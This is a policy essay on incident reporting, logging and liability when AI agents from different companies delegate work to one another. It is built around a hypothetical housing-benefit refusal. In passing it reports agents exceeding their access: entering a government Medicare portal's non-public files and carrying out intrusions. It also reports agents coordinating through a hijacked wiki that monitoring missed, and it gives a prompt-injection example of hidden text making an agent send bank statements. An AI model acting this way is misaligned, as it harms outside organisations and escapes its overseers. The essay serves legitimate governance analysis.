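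The other four rules would almost certainly produce no report. The company that built the language model would have no reason to hear about one refused claim, and its model did roughly what the office's software instructed it to do. The California and New York rules apply only to incidents far worse than a wrong decision about rent. The securities rule requires an "unauthorized occurrence" that endangers a company's information systems or data. Stale data does not involve an intrusion, so that rule would not apply even if the contractor were listed on a stock exchange.

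A data leak would get attention sooner. If hidden text in a tenancy agreement made the document-reading agent send bank statements to a stranger, existing rules would normally require the office to tell the data protection authority within 72 hours. But the report might include little about how one agent came to obey another, because the standard questions concern the data and the people affected.

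### What the draft guidelines leave out

What the rules would catch depends largely on how the Commission explains "serious incident". It opened a consultation on draft guidance on 26 September 2025 (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). The law firm Latham & Watkins (2025) expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026, but that date has passed and the Commission does not appear to have adopted one. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) notes that the draft covers only Article 73, so it would not settle what Article 55 requires of model developers.

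Fernández Ashman and colleagues, whose January 2026 article criticised the draft for assuming a single system and a single occurrence, had asked the Commission for several changes:

- The guidelines should recognise that unexpected behaviour can come from a system's interaction with other AI systems.
- They should cover cumulative and non-physical harm from many occurrences, including harm spread over several communities.
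- They should recognise that interacting systems can distort people's ability to make informed decisions.
- Users, researchers, civil society groups and whistleblowers should have a confidential way to report.

One example is Pravda, a Russian network that fed pro-Kremlin stories into several AI models, which then repeated them as legitimate information. No single chatbot answer does much harm, so a provider examining answers one at a time would find nothing to report.

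It isn't known whether the Commission will accept any of this, since there is no final text to compare with the draft. Commission guidelines also only interpret the Act and cannot add to its list of harms. Fernández Ashman and colleagues expected too much of them when they wrote that the text would become legally binding in August 2026. A distorted public debate would count only if it involved one of the four harms already listed, and widening the list would take new legislation.

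The gap is also narrower within one organisation than their criticism suggests. The Act's definition includes indirect harm, and the Commission's separate draft on classification would treat linked agents with a shared high-risk purpose as one system. An error that passes among the office's own agents would then be a malfunction of that system, and a single provider would be responsible for reporting it. The gap remains where the agents have different providers and no common purpose, as with the fuel stations whose pricing programs reacted to one another, because each provider could truthfully say that its own system had worked.

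Under the EU rules, the firm act legal notes, providers may group several similar incidents in one report if they meet the deadline for the earliest. The firm also finds that the reporting template has no clear field for whether a report is initial, intermediate or final. Adding one would be a small change and would help with failures between agents, including repeated ones, because the first account of the mechanism will often be wrong.

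### How companies disclose incidents now

Between 11 May and 2 July 2026, OpenAI's agents used DseWiki, a dormant German site for developers, to store results and leave hints for later agents. Swissinfo's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* cites four researchers who attributed 14,666 edits to 3,103 agents. OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September, 117 days after the activity began. Two days later, the Commission said it had received an incident report but did not say when or under which article.

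Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the event met the legal threshold, because nobody has identified a death, damaged infrastructure or a breach of fundamental rights. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* adds a second difficulty, which is that Article 55 applies once a model is on the market. OpenAI has said that an unreleased research model was mainly responsible for the separate Hugging Face intrusion. It is not publicly known whether the wiki agents ran on a released model.

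Lawyers have interpreted the Hugging Face case differently. In July, Arnold and Llerena (2026) used it in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* to argue for stronger information-sharing requirements. In October, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) concluded in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the incident was reportable in the EU but that future ones may not be. The involvement of GPT-5.6 Sol alongside the unreleased model supports their reading. If developers can avoid the duty to report by showing that only internal models were involved, the law will miss some of the riskiest testing.

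In another case, RubyGems, OpenAI was in contact with the AI Office but filed no formal report. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* attributes this to a Commission spokesperson and adds that the law isn't entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to require a report. The AI Office can request information before that question is settled. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying Euronews, reports that the office sent requests to both companies about the summer's intrusions after finding their voluntary disclosures insufficient. But the office can only ask about incidents it has heard of. Outside researchers discovered the wiki activity, and TNW notes that none of the monitoring in place had caught it.

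Manifold Security, which sells AI security, keeps a ledger of public incidents in which agents took harmful actions their operators had not intended. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026) reports that by 30 October the ledger held 59 incidents, dating from July 2025 to September 2026. The median time from the agent's first action to disclosure was 70 days. The disclosures fully explained the root cause in 24% of cases (about 14) and gave the exact model and version in 12% (about seven).

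Manifold has a commercial reason to find disclosure inadequate, and its count includes only public incidents. The 70 days include the time before a company noticed anything, so a company could take that long and still meet every deadline in the table. The missing details are more worrying, because another deployer that reads about a failure cannot tell whether it runs the same model and needs to act. Jack Nelson, security chief at the software company Ivanti, suggested to IT Brew that companies borrow from the public catalogue of software flaws, which identifies each flaw and the products it affects. For a failure between agents, an entry would need to name the model behind each agent and describe how the agents were connected.

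Victims may wait as long as the public to learn of an incident. In June 2026 an AI agent researching public spending on medicines got into a Medicare statistics portal run by the Australian government, including files that were not public. Help Net Security's *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (2026) adds that the agent is not believed to have reached personal medical information. OpenAI told Australia 84 days after the breach, according to TechRadar. Even an on-time report under the rules in the table might not have reached the Australian government, because those reports go to European and American authorities or investors. A useful reform would require an agent's operator to notify any outside organisation whose systems the agent entered, whether or not the event was serious enough to report to a regulator.

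### Missing records and results that do not repeat

A duty to report achieves little if nobody can establish what happened. In November 2026, NIST published *NIST Workshop on SI Incident Management* (IR 8621), a report on a May workshop with more than 400 participants. Participants warned that ordinary monitoring of networks and user accounts may not capture prompt injection or a change in a model's behaviour. They recommended recording more of an agent's reasoning and tool use. According to ExecutiveGov, they also proposed agreed formats for incident reports.

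Keeping every log is impractical. After investigators found that several US agencies lacked the logs to investigate the SolarWinds espionage campaign, a 2021 order told agencies to keep far more of them. The White House budget office replaced that order in May 2026. Federal News Network's *CISA wants agencies to maximize 'insight' from cyber data logging* (2026) quotes the office's finding that storing vast quantities of logs without a clear use was neither feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies.

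Under the newer federal baseline, which is more selective, agencies keep logs searchable for six months and retrievable for a year, according to Help Net Security's *CISA’s logging guidance works beyond government* (2026). If the Medicare portal had kept its logs for only 90 days, Australia would have had six days left to save the earliest ones when OpenAI contacted it. If the portal had kept them for six months, Australia would have had more than three months. The AI Act will also require providers and deployers of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months. For the benefits office, that should be long enough for most appeals, provided the contractor also keeps logs of its side of the exchange.

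Which records the office keeps matters as much as how long it keeps them. SC Media's *How to Build an AI Agent Incident Response Program* lists six things that investigators need, including the record of who delegated what authority, the output's later path through other systems and a snapshot of the agent's configuration. An ordinary server log would contain few of them. These records may also contain claimants' bank details. MeriTalk reports that participants in the NIST workshop acknowledged the conflict between preserving evidence and protecting sensitive information. Encrypting the contents and giving the key to a small investigation team would reduce that conflict but not remove it.

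Even with complete records, the same agents may not repeat a mistake, which makes it hard for an engineer to prove what caused it. The office can instead rerun the claim with and without the contractor's remark and report how often the mistake occurs in each case, but only while the same model is still available. An office that rents its model from a supplier doesn't control that, so it needs a contract that requires the supplier to preserve the version involved. Workshop participants asked for clauses of this kind, along with audit rights and a duty to notify customers of incidents.

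NIST plans further guidance on logging, information sharing and agents, but its road map sets no deadlines, according to MeriTalk. The office should not wait for that guidance before negotiating its next contract.

### Duplicate reports and too many reports

One intrusion by a developer's agents could require notices to the AI Office, a Californian emergency agency, a data protection authority and investors, each with its own form and deadline. National guidance may add to these differences. Mondaq's *AESIA's Specialised Technical Guides* describes a guide to serious-incident reports that Spain's AI supervisor has already issued. Staff who have to fill in several forms have less time to contain the agents.

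Some laws already limit duplicate reporting. Where other EU law imposes equivalent reporting on the provider of an Annex III system, Article 73 requires a separate report only for breaches of fundamental rights. SB 53 lets California accept compliance with a federal reporting standard in place of its own, if a suitable one is created. Freshfields reports that the Commission also wants its guidance to fit the OECD's common reporting framework. Authorities could go further by accepting one shared set of facts with a common incident number, and asking separately only for the additional information their own law requires.

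Over-reporting is also a reasonable worry, though the number of reports may be manageable. Suppose forty benefits offices each refuse 6,000 claims a year and later find that 2% of those refusals were wrong because of an AI agent. At an hour each, the resulting 4,800 reports would occupy about three full-time officials. Applying the same rule to every high-risk system in a country would produce far more reports, and officials might miss an important one.

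The EU code for general-purpose models suggests a way to limit the number of reports. Hennis points out that the AI Act never mentions near misses, but the code does in three places. Developers use them to identify risks, update a model's safety report and decide whether to reassess their whole safety framework. They do not have to send each one to the AI Office. A benefits office could likewise log every wrong refusal itself and report a pattern once several had the same source. But if a shared contractor caused a few errors at each of the forty offices, no single office would see the pattern, so each would still have to send a regulator its error counts and its suppliers' names.

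### Fear of liability, and what aviation did about it

People who expect to be punished for an incident have a reason not to report it. Help Net Security reports that 69% of the 600 security chiefs surveyed by Trellix, a security vendor, worried about their own liability. The EU code includes a reassurance for companies that reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing". Hennis thinks this makes it easier to report doubtful cases, and the wiki report is at least consistent with that. But the reassurance does not stop a claimant from using the facts in a report.

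Aviation has gone further in reporting near misses. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain while approaching Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly avoided the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots but had no regular way to warn pilots at other airlines.

The US aviation regulator set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the body that could suspend their licences. So in 1976 NASA, which could not punish them, began to collect the reports. NASA removes identifying details before it shares the lessons. The regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days and the event involved no accident or crime. Pilots, controllers and others now send roughly 100,000 reports a year, and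 analysts screen them for urgent hazards.

This is good evidence that confidentiality and a neutral recipient can persuade people to report. It is weaker evidence that reporting prevents accidents, because aircraft, training and air traffic control all improved over the same decades. The reports are also voluntary, so they can reveal a hazard but not how common it is.

A promise of immunity would give AI developers less reason to report near misses than it gives pilots. Without the waiver, the regulator could suspend a pilot's licence, but a developer whose agent nearly escapes a test usually faces no penalty. A confidential scheme for agents would probably work better alongside a firm duty to report serious incidents, with lower fines for companies that had already reported the near misses leading up to them.

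Aviation also separates near-miss reporting from accident investigation. The Belfer Center's *Learning from Cyber Incidents* came out of a 2021 workshop on an investigative body for cyber incidents modelled on the US National Transportation Safety Board. The US government created a Cyber Safety Review Board in 2022, but dismissed its members in January 2025. Markey's bill would establish an investigative board in law, which should make it harder to dismantle.

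Aviation's reports come from individuals as well as airlines. When an AI agent fails, the first person to notice might be a case officer, a contractor's engineer or the volunteer who looks after an old wiki. SB 53 requires California's Office of Emergency Services to accept reports from members of the public as well as developers. In the EU's draft Article 73 guidelines, Fernández Ashman and colleagues found no structured way for outsiders to report incidents. The refused applicant could complain to the market surveillance authority under another part of the Act, but she would first have to suspect that an AI agent was the problem.

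## Who answers when a delegation chain crosses companies

If the applicant finds out that an AI agent caused the refusal, she still has to work out which company is responsible. This was fairly easy in the original housing case, because the office had hired the contractor and the contractor's own data were out of date. It is much harder when one company's agent picks another company's agent during the work.

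### A third firm in the chain

Suppose the verification agent confirms the wage but can't match the applicant's address to its own records. It searches a public directory of agents, finds an address-matching service that belongs to a firm in another country, and sends it the address. The service replies that two adults live there. The verification agent adds this to its answer, and the decision agent refuses the claim.

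Nobody at the office has heard of the third firm, and nobody at the contractor chose it, although somebody there set up the agent to look for outside help. The third firm doesn't know that its answer will decide a housing claim. As in the original case, each company can say that its own agent worked normally.

All three policy tools work only if some company is required to act. An auditor needs someone with the power to open the third firm's records and fix what is wrong with them. A disclosure needs someone to keep it current, and the office can't list a firm it doesn't know about. A reporting deadline could start when the office learned of the wrong refusal, even though only the third firm could explain it.

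### Three tiers of shared rules

Gradient Institute's August 2026 report for Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources sorts such cases into three tiers by the minimum set of rules that two interacting agents share. The table lists some of the controls it suggests.

| Tier | Shared rules | Basis for trust | Suggested controls | Who can apply them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation governs every agent | It knows where each agent came from | Fixed formats for handoffs; logs of the whole chain; permissions that narrow with each delegation | The deploying organisation |
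| Federated governance | A contract or a platform's terms | The shared agreement | Agreed definitions; identities that everyone can check; signed logs; joint tests; cancellation periods | Each organisation for its own agents; the parties together, or the platform, for the rest |
| Open environments | None that an organisation can count on | Verification, if any is possible | Narrow tasks; limits on dealings with strangers; treating every reply as untrusted | Each organisation for its own agents; often nobody for the rest |

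The office's own agents fall under singular governance. The office's link to the contractor is federated because a contract covers it, but the contractor's link to the third firm is open. An organisation can easily misjudge its tier. The report warns that a system built for human customers or suppliers changes tier as soon as one of them starts using an agent. The office would make a similar mistake if it looked only at its contract and ignored what the contractor's agent does next.

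Gradient's researchers find that four governance practices come under particular stress when agents interact: attribution, authorisation, oversight and evaluation.

Attribution means tracing an outcome to the agents and organisations that caused it. It can fail because the records have gaps, or because nobody can pick out the decisive step in a complete record. Gaps are more likely when a chain crosses more companies. If each of three companies has an independent 90% chance of still holding usable records, an investigator can rebuild the whole chain only about 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). Better record-keeping would help with both problems, except when the harm came from many reasonable actions, none of them decisive.

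Authorisation means making sure that an agent acts with a mandate from the person or organisation it serves. In the report's example, a company lets its purchasing agent spend $20,000, then realises it meant $10,000 and lowers the limit. The agent checked its limit only at the start of a negotiation lasting several days, so it closes a deal above the new limit. Inside one organisation, a manager could cancel the order, but here the seller relies on the deal, and the buyer has to use the marketplace's dispute process.

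Oversight requires people who can see what agents are doing and step in. The office's staff can watch their own agents, but they can't see a pattern that spans several companies. Evaluation, which means checking that a system is fit for its purpose, is also limited because no single company can test a chain that includes other companies' agents.

Besides planting false documents, an auditor who followed the report would deliberately cause faults where the benefits office's agents hand over work, for example by delaying the verification agent's replies or making two tools contradict each other. The auditor would then check whether the system contained the fault or spread it. The auditor would also slip known errors into the case officers' approval queue at a normal workload. Finally, the auditor would ask the officers to reconstruct finished cases from the logs, and record how often they were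 right and how long they took.

The report proposes making joint tests a condition of the agreement with the contractor, so the auditor wouldn't have to rely on a simulated contractor. The auditor can't run a joint test with a third firm that nobody has identified, so the best available test is to see how the verification agent behaves when it encounters a capable, hostile agent it doesn't know.

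The office's disclosure record would also need to list each link's tier and the person who answers for the agent at each end. The report suggests that organisations assign accountability to roles in advance, so that it doesn't depend entirely on finding a decisive culprit afterwards. For the third firm, the accurate entry would be "open environment, owner unknown", from which a regulator could see where the office's control ended.

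The report makes no policy recommendations and leaves questions of law to others. It also draws on consultations with selected companies in several industries. In mid-2026, few of them were deliberately connecting agents to one another, and those that did often had only one agent active at a time. The case of the third firm is therefore more a forecast than a description of ordinary business practice, though the report notes that coding agents already use unvetted outside services.

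### Three legal rules under strain

In a June 2026 post on the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's blog, Srinivasan argues that American law on shared responsibility doesn't fit agents that choose other companies' agents at run time. The benefits office is in the EU, so these rules wouldn't apply to its case, but the same problems can arise under other legal systems.

Under the component parts doctrine, the maker of a sound part generally isn't liable for a dangerous product that someone else assembled from it, unless the maker took a substantial role in the assembly. Srinivasan objects that the doctrine assumes fixed parts, chosen in advance. A court would have to decide whether the verification agent's developer had "assembled" a product when the agent chose the parts by itself. However, the court might avoid that question by treating careless selection as a defect in the verification agent,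 since the developer designed how the agent chooses, even though it didn't choose the third firm.

Under the rule of respondeat superior, an employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work. Srinivasan takes this to require a principal who authorised the agent's specific actions, and nobody authorised the call to the third firm. That reading overstates the requirement, because employers are sometimes liable even for acts they forbade.

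A greater difficulty is that software isn't an employee. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) explains that the Restatement of Agency, an influential summary of American law, treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. On that view, the contractor answers for its own agent, but the address service is the third firm's instrument. Agency law may still apply to the companies themselves. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California let a job applicant argue that a vendor of AI hiring software was liable for discrimination as the employer's agent.

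When several parties contribute to one harm, a court may treat them as joint tortfeasors, meaning they share liability for it. Srinivasan accepts that this could work in theory. But without a record of what passed between the agents, a claimant could hardly prove which agent caused the harm, and a court would have no basis for dividing the blame.

Courts have sometimes eased that burden. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters fired carelessly towards a third man, and a pellet hit him in the eye. California's highest court required each hunter to prove that he hadn't caused the injury. However, the injured man could name both careless hunters, whereas the housing applicant can't name the third firm, which may not have been careless.

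This last argument is the strongest of Srinivasan's three, and it supports the post's main proposal, compulsory traceability. Regulators would require a record of every handoff, showing which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and which developer built it. A common identity standard would connect each agent to its developer. Some of the technology already exists, since the OpenTelemetry project has published conventions for recording agents' actions and tool calls. Srinivasan argues that there is still no legal duty to use it.

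The record should also name the company that operates each agent, a detail the proposal leaves out. The contractor may have bought its verification agent from a developer that has no control over where the agent looks for addresses. Even a complete record would not settle who should pay when every agent behaved reasonably.

Srinivasan therefore also asks legislators to set rules for dividing liability, and suggests three. Suppose the applicant loses €2,000, and a court assigns 50% of the fault to the office, 20% to the contractor and 30% to the third firm, which has gone out of business. If each company pays only its own share, she recovers €1,400. Under joint and several liability, she can collect the full €2,000 from the office, which then has to recover what it can from the contractor.

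The remaining option is to presume that the developer of the "orchestrating" agent bears primary responsibility unless that developer shows otherwise. This would be hard to apply here, because the decision agent started the chain and the verification agent extended it. Each developer could argue that the other's agent was the orchestrator.

### What present law settles

California's AB 316 has been in force since 1 January 2026. According to Srinivasan, it bars a defendant that "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. That wording covers all three companies, although Srinivasan objects that the law does not specify which of them loses this defence. The more serious gap is that AB 316 still allows evidence about causation and about other parties' share of the fault, so the contractor could still blame the third firm.

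The EU AI Act's split between providers and deployers also leaves gaps in a chain like this one. *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati, 2026) finds that the code of practice for the most capable models acknowledges risks that emerge only when agents interact, but doesn't explain how to reduce them or whether model providers are responsible for them. The high-risk duties may not apply to the third firm, because it sells address matching as a general service. The written agreements that the Act requires between providers and suppliers also can't cover a supplier that an agent will choose later.

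The applicant might do better under EU data protection law. If the office and the contractor are both responsible for damage from the same unlawful processing of her data, she can claim the full amount from either one, and whichever pays can recover the other's share. A contractor that processes data on the office's behalf also remains fully liable to the office if it passes the work to another processor that fails in its duties. A law can therefore protect the victim first and let the companies divide the liability later. These rules wouldn't help, however, if the chain caused harm without breaching data protection law.

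The EU's revised product liability directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, takes a similar approach to defective products, including software. It covers injury, damaged property and lost data, so it would not cover a missed benefit payment.

### The AI Agent Accountability Act

American hacking law generally requires someone to have broken into a computer knowingly or intentionally, which is hard to prove against a company that didn't know what its agent was doing. On 1 October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act to deal with this problem.

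MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes a bill that would make an operator liable if it knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused damage or loss by hacking. A developer would face civil and criminal liability if it failed to build in reasonable safeguards when it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack. Federal and state attorneys general could also sue to block offences.

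*AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that the senators have introduced the bill. It had not passed by 9 November, when Dickinson Wright published its article. The bill's prospects look poor, since Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes Hawley as at odds with much of his own party and the White House over AI regulation.

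Even if Congress passed the bill, it would settle little about who is responsible in a long delegation chain. An office that had never heard of the third firm's agent could hardly be running it "knowingly". The bill would mostly make each company answer for the agents it builds or operates, and only for hacking, not for a false statement about who lives at an address.

### Contracts that move the cost

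Companies also divide responsibility by contract. Dickinson Wright reports that a major AI provider's updated commercial terms make the business customer "solely responsible" if the AI makes a mistake. The benefits office could have such a clause in its agreement for the decision agent, and the contractor could have the same clause in the agreement for its own agent.

A clause of this kind can't normally take away the applicant's rights, because she never signed it. It affects who bears the cost after she wins. If a court ordered the office to pay €2,000 for an error that came mostly from the model, the clause might stop the office from recovering anything from the provider. The provider would then have less financial reason to fix the fault, although it might be the only company that could.

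Legislators could limit these clauses. The Senate Judiciary Committee's text of the *AI LEAD Act*, an earlier US bill, includes a title on "unconscionable liability limitations". The bill also leans towards holding developers responsible. According to the committee's summary, a deployer can be liable if it substantially modifies a system or intentionally misuses it. A benefits office that used its agents as intended would probably meet neither condition, even if it had never checked where their facts came from.

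### Three places to put the duties

A law requiring audits, disclosures and incident reports for a chain like this one could assign those duties to the deployer who started the chain, to each operator for its own link, or to the platform that connects the agents.

Placing them on the deployer gives the applicant someone she can find, because the office she applied to is the one that refused her. But the office may know less about the error than any other company in the chain, and it has no right to inspect the third firm. A small public body would carry the risk of decisions made by other companies' software, and a large supplier's standard contract could leave it with the whole cost.

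The best reply is that the office controls whether the chain can affect anyone. Without understanding the third firm's software, it can forbid the contractor to use unnamed agents and refuse to act on household claims it hasn't confirmed. The objection about cost is still reasonable, so a law that made deployers responsible first should also protect their right to recover money from a supplier at fault.

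If each operator were responsible for its own link, the duties would fall on the companies that hold the records and can make repairs. The third firm would have to explain its address data, and the contractor would have to explain why it chose that firm. But all three companies could meet their duties while the applicant still lost her benefit, because each agent had worked as its operator intended. The three policy tools are supposed to catch this failure.

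Regulating handoffs as well as agents would close part of that gap. The law could, for instance, require a sender to attach the source and date of every factual claim, and a receiver to set aside anything it hadn't asked for. In the housing case, the contractor and the office would both have broken such a rule. No handoff rule would cover harm from agents reacting to one another without exchanging messages, as the fuel-pricing programs did.

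A platform is better placed to notice patterns that no participant can see. It can check identities, keep a common log and suspend an agent that causes trouble. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources report leaves many controls on large groups of agents to whoever runs the shared infrastructure. It cites Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026 and lets the merchant and the banks involved recognise that an agent made a purchase.

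But many chains have no such platform. The directory in the housing example only lists agents, and the messages pass directly between the contractor and the third firm. Agents that follow an open protocol such as A2A can also connect without an intermediary. Where a platform does exist, heavy liability might lead it to admit only large, well-insured firms.

Supporters of platform duties can answer that a platform need not pay for every mistake its users make. Its duties could be limited to confirming who operates each agent, preserving records and passing on warnings. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, which concerns agents that act for consumers, takes some steps in this direction. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reports that NIST would identify or develop standards for verifying an agent's identity and actions, and for giving and withdrawing consent to delegation. According to FindKnowDo's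 *Senator Warner Circulates Draft Bill on AI Agents*, a draft would also stop an agent from handing authority to other agents without the user's specific consent.

The same draft lets platforms block a consumer's agent only on limited grounds, such as a missing registration or repeated malicious activity. It would be unfair to hold a platform fully liable for agents it wasn't allowed to refuse. Davis Wright Tremaine adds that the bill raises questions about liability when an agent exceeds its authority or obeys a planted instruction.

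For decisions about someone's rent, the deployer should answer to the applicant first. Each operator should have a separate legal duty to keep a signed record of its own link in the delegation chain and give it to investigators. The office, as deployer, would commission the audit, maintain the disclosure and report the wrongful refusal, and the contractor would have to supply the facts the office needed for this. Any platform involved would confirm identities and preserve messages, but would not take over the office's duties.

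That arrangement still depends on knowing who operates each agent. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources report cites research on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where investigators could find only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents. Until reliable identities are common, a company whose agent accepts a claim from an unidentified agent should be treated as having made the claim itself. The contractor would then answer to the office for the second adult, even if nobody found the third firm.
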